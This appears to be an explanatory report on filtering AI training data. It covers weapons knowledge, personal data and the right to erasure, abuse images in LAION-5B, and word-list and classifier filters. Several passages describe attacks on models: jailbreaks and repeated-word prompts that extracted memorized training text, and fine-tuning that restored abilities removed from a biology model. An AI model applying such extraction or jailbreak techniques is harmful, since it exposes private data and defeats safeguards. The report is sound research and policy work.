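Removing even a modest amount of other useful knowledge can change the decision. In the virology example, waiting was worth 6.4 and including the papers at once was worth 4. If the filter also removes other knowledge worth d in each of the two periods, waiting is worth 6.4 − 2d. It is then the better choice only if d is less than 1.2, or 12% of what the papers themselves are worth in one period. When the possible loss is 800, including the papers is worth −140, and waiting remains better until d reaches about 73.

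A developer could estimate d for expert work by training two large models that differ only in the filter and having scientists use both on real projects without knowing which is which. Training the pair would cost about $5.5 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues give for their 32-billion-weight model.

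## Hazardous knowledge

A filter aimed at weapons removes some ordinary science too, and anyone with the right documents can cheaply undo its effect on a published model. Developers therefore have to decide subject by subject whether exclusion is worthwhile. Five tests can help:

- Severity: how much harm could the worst use cause?
- Separability: can a filter remove the dangerous part and leave the useful part?
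- Share of the corpus: how much of the training text concerns the subject?
- Availability: how easily could someone find the same knowledge elsewhere?
- Legitimate users: how many people need it for their work?

Each test relates to a quantity in the virology example. Severity determines the possible loss, which was 80 in one version and 800 in another. Separability and the share of the corpus largely determine how much other knowledge the filter destroys. Availability lowers the share of the harm that exclusion prevents, because someone who can find the knowledge elsewhere doesn't need the model. The number of legitimate users affects how much the papers are worth. A subject can do badly on one test and still be worth excluding if the possible loss is large enough.

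Four subjects compare roughly as follows:

| | Dangerous pathogens | Chemical weapons | Nuclear physics | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst use | A pandemic | Mass poisoning in one area | A nuclear explosion, but only with scarce materials | Failure of essential services |
| Separable? | Partly | Partly | Weapons design yes, physics no | Hardly |
| Share of corpus | Small | Small | Small | Large, counting ordinary code |
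| Available elsewhere? | Many facts, but hard to combine | Many facts, fewer working methods | Physics yes, weapons design mostly secret | Mostly |
| Legitimate users | Few for the most dangerous parts | Some | Many for physics, few for weapons design | Millions of programmers |

### Knowledge that is already public

Availability is the hardest of these to judge. A model can make public facts more useful by explaining and combining them, so filtering may still be worthwhile even though most of the text a developer would leave out comes from the public web.

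Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use one of the models without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Everyone still made critical mistakes. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a 2.8-fold improvement over the internet group would be acceptable and a fivefold one would create significant additional risk. The improvement with Opus 4 was about 2.5-fold, close enough to the 2.8-fold threshold that the company felt it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

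The groups were small and the margins of error were wide, at 11 to 13 points. The trial also can't show that filtering would have helped, because participants could use Claude's research tools.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, according to the experts the company consulted, models could contribute most by helping repeatedly with work that takes a long time. The company's safeguards therefore don't aim to block single facts that are easy to look up. By the same reasoning, a developer gains little by filtering out every page that names a dangerous substance. It would do better to filter out the rarer, detailed technical documents that someone would need during weeks of work.

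### Dangerous pathogens

The case for exclusion is strongest for the virology of dangerous pathogens, mainly because the potential harm is so severe. A virus can spread far from where someone releases it, and Anthropic concentrates on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. Some people seek this kind of help. In September 2026, the Florida news station WDBO reported on an Anthropic study of misuse that included a request to help make a virus more harmful.

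Models already contain a good deal of knowledge about virology. On one virology test that combines text and images, experts averaged 22.1%, and even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older than Opus 4, scored higher.

Vaccine makers, doctors and students need much of virology, so filtering out all of it would be too broad. A developer could instead filter out work on making pathogens more harmful or easier to spread, and keep immunology, diagnosis and public health. Few people need the excluded material, and a developer that keeps its model weights private could offer it to vetted laboratories through a separate model or module.

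How much harm excluding the papers would prevent depends partly on how much someone can do with written knowledge alone. Most experts Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by working in a laboratory, was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the papers are less dangerous, so excluding them prevents less harm.

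### Chemical and nuclear weapons

A chemical attack can kill many people, but it does not spread from person to person as an infection can. Anthropic gave priority to biology, so it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own on Opus 4 and relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes. The classifiers it introduced with the model also covered only biological weapons at first.

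Knowledge of chemical weapons is hard to separate from useful chemistry. Manufacturers of medicines and pesticides use many of the same reactions, and emergency crews need to know how toxic substances affect people. In the filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues, overly aggressive filters mainly lowered the combined score for ordinary chemistry and biology, so the results don't show which subject is easier to protect. For an open-weight model, a narrow filter for documents on producing or spreading chemical weapons is reasonable, but a filter for toxic chemistry in general would remove too much.

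Nuclear physics as a whole is a poor candidate for exclusion, because power stations and hospitals depend on it and any university library covers it. Governments have kept most of weapons design secret for decades, so it is much easier to separate, and a corpus of public web pages probably contains little of it. Anyone trying to build a weapon would also need materials that states guard closely. Excluding the little weapons design in the corpus would therefore have few drawbacks but might not achieve much.

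A developer may also not know which pages to leave out. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models but gives the company only high-level results and guidance, to protect sensitive information. A company would probably need the agency's help to build a precise filter.

Most public writing about nuclear weapons is news, history or policy, which a filter could easily mistake for something dangerous. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes harmless conversations about current events that the company's nuclear classifier had flagged. A second system recognized that they were harmless by looking at several flagged conversations together. A training filter that judges each page separately would lack that context and might discard newspaper reports that voters and students have good reason to ask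 about.

### Attack and defence in software

Computer security does badly on almost every test except severity, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 100 characters and fails if someone enters a longer one. A programmer repairs it by adding a line that rejects longer names. The repair protects users who install it, but anyone who compares the two versions can see how to attack the old one, which many computers may go on running for months.

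Defenders also carry out attacks. Companies hire specialists to break into their systems, and a researcher who finds a flaw often has to demonstrate an attack to convince the software's owner that the flaw is serious. A criminal might take the same steps without permission. A filter can't distinguish the two uses, because the text describing the steps is the same.

Even a broad filter for security texts might not remove the dangerous ability. Finding a flaw depends largely on understanding code, and developers want their models to understand code well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation lists coding among the main subjects of the models' training data. A model that had never trained on a page about security could still detect that a program doesn't check the length of a name. It might also find flaws that nobody had discovered when its training data was collected. A developer could leave out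 collections of working malicious programs, which few users need a model to reproduce, but this would not remove the general skill of finding flaws.

A developer that wants to publish such a model can instead give defenders access first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, did this with its model GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework also lists defensive work among the benefits of open weights, since security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own computers to look for flaws or respond to an attack.

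This approach suits software because defenders can use the delay to fix flaws. A similar delay would help less with pathogens, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program.

### What developers disclose about filtering

OpenAI has said more than most companies about excluding weapons knowledge from a language model. According to its documentation, it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025.

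*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. If forty pages in those datasets explained a technique, the model would train on about twenty of them. The cut weakens the model in biology generally without targeting the hazardous material, and a model can still learn a fact from twenty pages.

OpenAI did not disclose how the filters worked or how much text they removed. It did use adversarial fine-tuning to test whether an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, dangerous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the fine-tuned model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This is useful evidence about the released model, but it does not show whether the filter helped, because OpenAI published no comparison with the same model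 trained on unfiltered data.

The evidence about Claude Opus 4 is weaker. Some people have claimed online that Anthropic filtered weapons knowledge from the model's training data to keep it below the threshold for stricter safeguards. The system card's description of the training data mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including the removal of duplicates and "classification", which could mean a filter for weapons knowledge or one for spam. The card's section on weapons tests doesn't mention a filter for weapons knowledge.

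Anthropic's separate account of the safeguards for Opus 4 lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and access controls, but not data filtering. Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiments three months after the model's release, but did not say whether any released model had used the filter. The claim may be true, but these documents do not confirm it. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarizes the company's models, describes the training data for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

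Filtering is nevertheless an accepted practice in the industry. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, lists it among common ways to limit what models can do. GovAI's August 2026 survey classes both filtering and further training after pretraining as safeguards that act on the model itself. Tse and colleagues recommend filtering for open-weight models as one of the most durable defenses available, but warn that researchers haven't established which training content produces which abilities.

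Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies conceal how they pretrain their models because of competition and concern about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said of filtering. Companies may also not know how well their filters work at full scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

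A company could report the share of documents it removed on each subject, estimate how many were harmless, and compare small models trained with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published such figures for Deep Ignorance while keeping the hazardous documents private.

### Evo 2, ESM3 and biological databases

The developers of some biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a DNA sequence model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. The exclusion does not cover viruses that infect only bacteria. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version.

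This kind of filter is easier to build than one for web pages. Biological databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can select viruses by their labels instead of judging whether each document is dangerous.

ESM3's developers found that the exclusion made the open model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. The effect on Evo 2 is less clear. Black and colleagues improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had left out. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the exclusion had reduced those abilities.

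A label also identifies the organism, not how dangerous it is. Maiwald and colleagues found that excluding data from the training of their own protein models most affected predictions of hidden amino acids for viruses that infect humans but were not on the team's list of pathogens of concern.

Someone who can download the missing sequences can spend less than $100 to restore most of what the filter removed. This is the main argument for controlling dangerous biological data at the source. A database could leave most records open but require researchers to identify themselves and explain their work before downloading the most sensitive ones. The sets of viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues used show how broad or narrow such a rule could be. The broadest set covered all viral proteins and others that resemble them, and narrower sets covered viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that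 infect humans, pathogens of concern, or only influenza A.

A narrower rule would inconvenience fewer researchers, but it might restrict the wrong data. Excluding every viral protein barely changed the largest model's predictions about mutations in the influenza family, so restricting influenza sequences alone would probably have had little effect on those predictions.

Controls would work best for data not yet published. Many people already have copies of today's public databases, and those copies, like the weights of a published model, can't be recalled. A laboratory that makes new measurements of how mutations change a virus could still restrict access to its results. But scientists tracking an outbreak need to share sequences quickly, so a slow approval process could lead to deaths. The controls would also achieve little if a database in another country published the same data without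 restrictions.

### If other developers include the data

A developer that excludes hazardous data may also achieve little if an attacker can use another model. Tse and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a new release adds to what is already possible. They consider this risk minimal if an open model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to obtain elsewhere. OpenAI likewise asked whether gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

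The virology example shows when this objection is decisive. Suppose exclusion would prevent 90% of the harm if no other model had the knowledge, and that q is the probability that an attacker can get equally good help from another model. The share of the harm that exclusion prevents is then:

f = 0.9 × (1 − q)

When the possible loss was 80 and the developer could add the papers late without any loss, excluding them was better only if f was above 0.75, which under this formula means q must be below about 0.17. When the possible loss was 800, f only had to be above 0.075, so excluding them is better as long as q is below about 0.92. The availability of other models is therefore a good reason to include data that might cause moderate harm, but a much weaker reason when the possible harm is catastrophic.

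The objection is also weaker for a leading developer, whose model may be the first of its kind that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model only with those already available, many small increases in risk can add up. For instance, if each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 7%, the risk would nearly double, although no single release seemed important.

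*On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that cautious developers could leave such information out voluntarily, and that others might follow once the practice became normal and good tools were available. It also describes training data as relatively easy to regulate. OpenAI's reuse of its GPT-4o filters supports part of the case for voluntary exclusion, since a company can apply an existing filter to another model with little extra work. But a developer that sees dangerous knowledge as a selling point would have no reason to follow, and a regulator without access to a company's data would find it hard to check what had been removed.

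Another possibility is to clean a corpus that many developers share. *Is there a safe version of the common crawl* considers this for Common Crawl, a public collection of about 400 terabytes of web pages that developers of large language models commonly use. A cleaned version would help developers who lack the money or expertise to build their own filters. But if the original stayed online, an attacker could collect hazardous text by comparing the two versions to find the removed pages. The organization maintaining the corpus would have to remove those pages from the original too, and older copies would still exist.

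O'Brien worries that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. O'Brien wants developers of open-weight models to invest immediately in safeguards that survive tampering, and expects this to require new science.

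## Personal data

Unlike weapons knowledge, which threatens people nobody can name in advance, a leaked home address harms one particular person. That person usually finds out only after training that a model can reproduce the address. Suppose one of the forty pages about Quellby gives the address of its former mayor, who has since received threats. She wants that one line removed soon, but she doesn't mind if the model retains information about the pear festival.

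The harm a person might suffer from having her details in a model is far smaller than the harm of an epidemic, so a remedy that prevents most of the harm to her may be good enough. But personal details are scattered over millions of pages, so a developer can't leave them out of the training data as a single subject, and the law gives each person a separate claim.

### How a model memorizes an address

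A model has memorized a passage if training has left it giving that exact text a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. The tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50. If the model gives those tokens the probabilities p₁ to p₅₀, its chance of writing all of them in one attempt is:

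P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model has probability P of producing a passage in one attempt, its chance of producing the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 0.9, P is only about 0.5%, but someone who asks 134 times has about an even chance of getting the passage. If the model had not memorized the passage and gave each token a probability of 0.3, P would be about 7 in 10²⁷, too low for any practical number of attempts to be likely to produce it.

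In 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models wrote it out about a thousand times as often as a sequence that appeared once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found larger models also memorize more. Among similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less training text, so people who write in a small language may be more exposed.

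A model can also produce a detail it never memorized. Many employers build email addresses from people's names, so a model might guess the mayor's correctly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues that testers should also run every extraction test on comparable text the model never trained on. In its simplest example, ChatGPT was asked to repeat a passage, and did so equally well with a television script it had probably trained on and with newly written prose. A correct guess may hurt the mayor as much as a memorized address would, but removing her page from the training data would not prevent the guess.

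### What testers get out of deployed models

Companies train their chatbots not to recite training data, but testers have repeatedly got them to do it. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to write out training text instead. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages, some with real people's contact details.

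*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of it and Grok 3 reproduced 70%. GPT-4.1 was harder to jailbreak and refused to continue after about 4%.

A famous novel is an extreme case because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. The mayor's address appears on one page, so a model is much less likely to have memorized it. Still, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites early extraction work that recovered hundreds of exact passages, including rare and sensitive ones. A model with a low average rate of memorization can still reveal a particular person's address.

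### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies if, for example, the organization no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. It also applies if the person objects to the processing and the organization has no overriding reason to continue. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 12 normally gives the organization one month to tell the person what it has done, or three in complicated cases.

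A developer can delete the mayor's page from its corpus in minutes. It may also have to do something about the model if the weights count as personal data, but European authorities have disagreed about whether they do.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that the weights record only statistical relations between fragments of words, and that none of these fragments identifies anyone. On this view, a person can demand that a chatbot stop giving out her address, but her rights do not extend to the model inside it.

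The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights look nothing like the original text. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from it directly, and very unlikely that a user could obtain the data by asking questions, even by accident. Authorities have to judge each model separately and consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

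The extraction results support the Board's position. A compressed file doesn't look like text either, but it still contains the document. Developers tend to resist this comparison. For instance, Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) denies in a footnote that it means to imply a model contains a copy of its training data, and says the model memorizes "attributes" from which it can sometimes generate that data. But the Board's test depends only on whether someone can get the information back, not on which description is better.

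Under that test, a model that counts as anonymous today might no longer do so after someone publishes a better attack. Developers of open-weight models take a greater risk, since they cannot patch the copies people have downloaded.

According to *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), the right to erasure assumes that an organization can identify and reverse what it did with personal data, but what a model learns is spread across its weights. CERRE concludes that developers can't comply by repairing a finished model and must build compliance into its design.

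### Amendments before the EU

The EU is now revising these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027.

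Under the Council's text, developers could use personal data to build and run AI models without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Many already rely on this legal basis, although its use for training has been disputed (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). People would keep a right to object. The Council also kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the Board's test would still apply. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026).

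The drafts were most specific about removing sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation. A February draft from the Council of the EU would have required developers that found such data in a model to remove it or, if this took disproportionate effort, to keep it out of the model's answers. The May version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes such effort as a case where erasing memorized data would mean "re-engineering" the model or would be technically impossible. According to Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, developers would also have to document the process and could not use the exemption for data that users type into prompts.

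The October position still allows training on sensitive data with safeguards, according to White. If the fallback in the drafts becomes law, the EU will accept in statute that some training can't be undone and that blocking the answer is then enough. This may be the only workable rule for existing models, but it weakens the incentive to design future models so that data can be removed, because developers can claim the exemption more easily if they make removal harder.

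### Orders to delete the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has dealt with the same difficulty by requiring companies to destroy the whole model. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' images. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

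Such an order depends only on how the company made the model, so no one has to find the data in the weights or show that an attacker could extract it. It also takes away what the company gained, which deleting the original photos would not do.

The Board is more lenient. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then anonymizes it, the Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running that model, so the earlier violation should not affect its use. If personal data remains in the model, authorities can choose any measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, up to ordering the developer to erase it.

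Deleting the model would be a disproportionate response to the mayor's request. Everalbum's models depended on the photographs, whereas her address is one line among trillions of words. Even if a company saved up a thousand people's requests before retraining a model like the one Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million, the computing would cost $2,750 per request. Waiting for the next planned training run would avoid that cost, but the run may be many months away, and she is entitled to an answer within one month. Sharded training would shorten the wait, though it can make a model much less accurate.

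### Leaving out sources, scrubbing and removing duplicates

Because requests arrive so late, developers try to reduce what a model memorizes during training. The simplest precaution is to leave out sources that contain mostly personal details, such as people-search sites and leaked databases. Leaving them out removes little useful knowledge, but it doesn't help the mayor, whose address is on an ordinary page about her town.

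Scrubbing keeps the page and replaces names, telephone numbers and addresses with placeholders. Software recognizes a telephone number easily, but it may miss that "the pink house opposite the bakery" is an address. Even a scrubber that finds 99% of telephone numbers would leave a million in a corpus that contains 100 million. Removing every name would also prevent a model from learning who wrote a novel or governs a country, so a developer has to decide whose names to keep.

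Removing duplicates helps because a model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. If the mayor's page appears ten times in the corpus and the developer deletes nine copies, Kandpal and colleagues' result suggests that the model will reproduce it about a thousand times less often. The developer loses very little, since the extra copies teach the model almost nothing new. But a program that looks for identical text will miss a page that gives the same address in different words, and a model can memorize some passages after training on a single copy.

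Google's experience suggests that these measures do not fully prevent memorization. The company filtered certain personal information out of the data for its Gemma 2 models and tried to reduce recitation, but still detected memorization when it tested them. Later Gemma models memorized less because Google changed their design and training.

### When removing one record exposes another

Removing the records most at risk from the training data can make other records more vulnerable. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a model to find the training examples that were easiest to expose, removed them, and trained a new model on the rest. If the remaining examples had stayed as safe as before, privacy should have improved by a factor of 15. It improved by a factor of 2, so the remaining examples were about 7.5 times as exposed as they would otherwise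 have been.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, suggests that when some records are removed, the model memorizes others more strongly to make up for the lost information. Suppose only two pages in a corpus mention a lane outside Quellby, one giving the mayor's address and the other her neighbor's. A model trained on both pages can learn what they have in common. If the mayor's page is removed, the neighbor's is the only source on the lane, and the model may learn it word for word.

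The effect also occurs in language models. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that after researchers removed some people's email addresses and retrained, they could extract other addresses that they could not extract before. This was exact unlearning, so even fully removing one person's data on request can expose the data of someone who made no request. Adding more personal data also increased the risk for people already in the training set, and some addresses that could not be extracted at one stage of training could be extracted at a later one. A developer therefore has to repeat its privacy tests whenever the data or the model changes.

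### Limiting every record's influence in advance

Differential privacy avoids this problem by protecting every record equally, whichever other records are in the corpus. It is a property of the training procedure. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in a single record, and let M(D) be the model that results from training on D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

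Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is almost the same inequality that defines approximate unlearning, but differential privacy guarantees it beforehand for every record, while unlearning has to achieve it after someone asks for a deletion. If ε and δ are small, anything the model might do is nearly as likely whether or not the mayor's page was in the corpus, so deleting the page later could change little.

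To get this guarantee, the developer alters the basic training step:

new weights = old weights − step size × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

Clipping shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed length C, which limits how far one record can move the weights. The developer then adds random noise in proportion to C. The noise hides the change from any single record, but changes that thousands of records have in common add up and stand out from it.

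In 2025, Google published VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it trained entirely in this way. Its guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained without the mayor's page had a one-in-a-million chance of writing her address, a model trained with it would have at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance, since e² is about 7.4.

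That holds only if the address is in one sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. With seven copies, ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. A one-in-a-million chance could then become a certainty without breaking the guarantee. Differential privacy therefore works best after the developer has removed duplicates. Because it protects individual records, it still does little for someone whose details appear on hundreds of different pages.

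In practice, VaultGemma did better than this worst case. Google's researchers gave it the openings of about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization, exact or approximate, although they had trained it with the older Gemma 2 recipe.

The loss in ability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
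| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers put VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without this protection. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer recipe. But the protection probably contributed to the drop of nearly three quarters in the trivia score, because trivia questions often concern facts that few pages mention. The training procedure treats an obscure fact about a composer the same way as the mayor's address.

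Training also took much more computing. To keep the noise from swamping what the model learned, each update used about 518,000 sequences (some 530 million tokens), more than sixty times as many tokens as an update in the Olmo 3 run. The 100,000 updates processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, nearly ten times what Olmo 3's larger model processed in pretraining, even though this model had only a thirty-second as many weights. Developers of leading general-purpose models are unlikely to accept this much extra computing, but it may be reasonable for a hospital that wants to train a small model on patients' letters.

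### Blocking the answer

For a model already in use, the quickest response is a filter that stops the address from reaching the user. A company can add one within hours.

The filter has to recognize the address in every form. In 2023 Ippolito and colleagues studied filters that block exact copies of training text, and found that models still produced the text with small changes, such as different capitalization. A broader filter also blocks harmless answers. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A company that uses such a filter also has to keep a list of what to block, so it still stores the information it was supposed to erase.

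Removing the data from the weights would avoid all this, but most unlearning methods only hide what a model knows. Until these methods improve, a company with a closed model can best protect the mayor by blocking her address at once, deleting the page from its corpus, and training its next model from scratch on the corrected data. The developer of an open-weight model can do only the last two.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

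A developer has to keep child sexual abuse images out of its data whether or not a model would learn anything from them, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. The children in the images also suffer further harm each time someone copies them.

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images with their captions. Many developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries that probably led to images of child sexual abuse. He had compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and child protection organizations confirmed about a thousand of them.

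LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from child protection organizations to remove 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless images would have removed millions of them. Fingerprint matching produces very few such errors, but it finds only images that investigators have already catalogued.

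Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a downloadable image generator, had learned from part of LAION-5B. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after releasing it, but people who had already downloaded it could go on sharing it.

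Nobody knows how much those images affected what the model can produce. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but pointed out that a model can also combine what it learns separately about children and about adult sexual content. Removing the illegal images is necessary, but it does not prevent a model from generating new ones. To prevent this through training data, a developer also has to exclude either legal pornography or images of children from each model's training data.

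## Contested content

A weapons manual or a home address is dangerous because of the facts in it. With racist abuse, pornography or propaganda, developers worry mainly about how a model will behave, for example that it will insult users or present a movement's slogans as plain truth. A model can acquire such tendencies from millions of documents, each of which contributes very little. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering would do little against abusive writing.

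People also disagree about what belongs in the category. Two chemists will usually agree on whether a document explains how to make a nerve agent, but two readers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, a novel pornographic or a party's leaflet extremist. This weakens the argument for waiting, which depends on a developer learning something in the meantime. Experiments can't settle what counts as an insult, though they can measure how often a model insults people.

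The possible loss is also usually smaller. One abusive answer does far less harm than an epidemic, though a popular model may give many such answers. In the virology example, including the papers immediately was better than waiting whenever the possible loss was below 68, even if they could never be removed. Of the five tests for hazardous subjects, contested content does worst on separability, and it has many legitimate users, including moderators, historians, novelists and sex educators.

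### What a word list removed from C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that developers used to train several early language models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, first written to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Of 100,000 removed pages sorted by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The list included the word "sex", so the filter would also have removed a page on sex discrimination law.

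Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of these removed pages and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

They also estimated which variety of English each page used. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels came from a program developed on tweets, so they are rough for web pages. African American English was rare in C4 mainly for reasons other than the filter, since the published figures imply that it made up only about 0.11% of the pages before filtering and 0.07% afterwards.

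Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering training data with lists of banned words. A word that is a slur from one speaker can be friendly from another, and people can write hateful things without using any listed word.

### Filters that disagree with one another

Many developers now use classifiers, which judge a whole sentence or document. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They searched the pages for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonized countries and related minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

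| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
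| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers consistently remove mentions of women most. The pattern is clear for three of the five filters, but with Perspective the differences are tiny, and the HateBase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Part of the gap also comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women.

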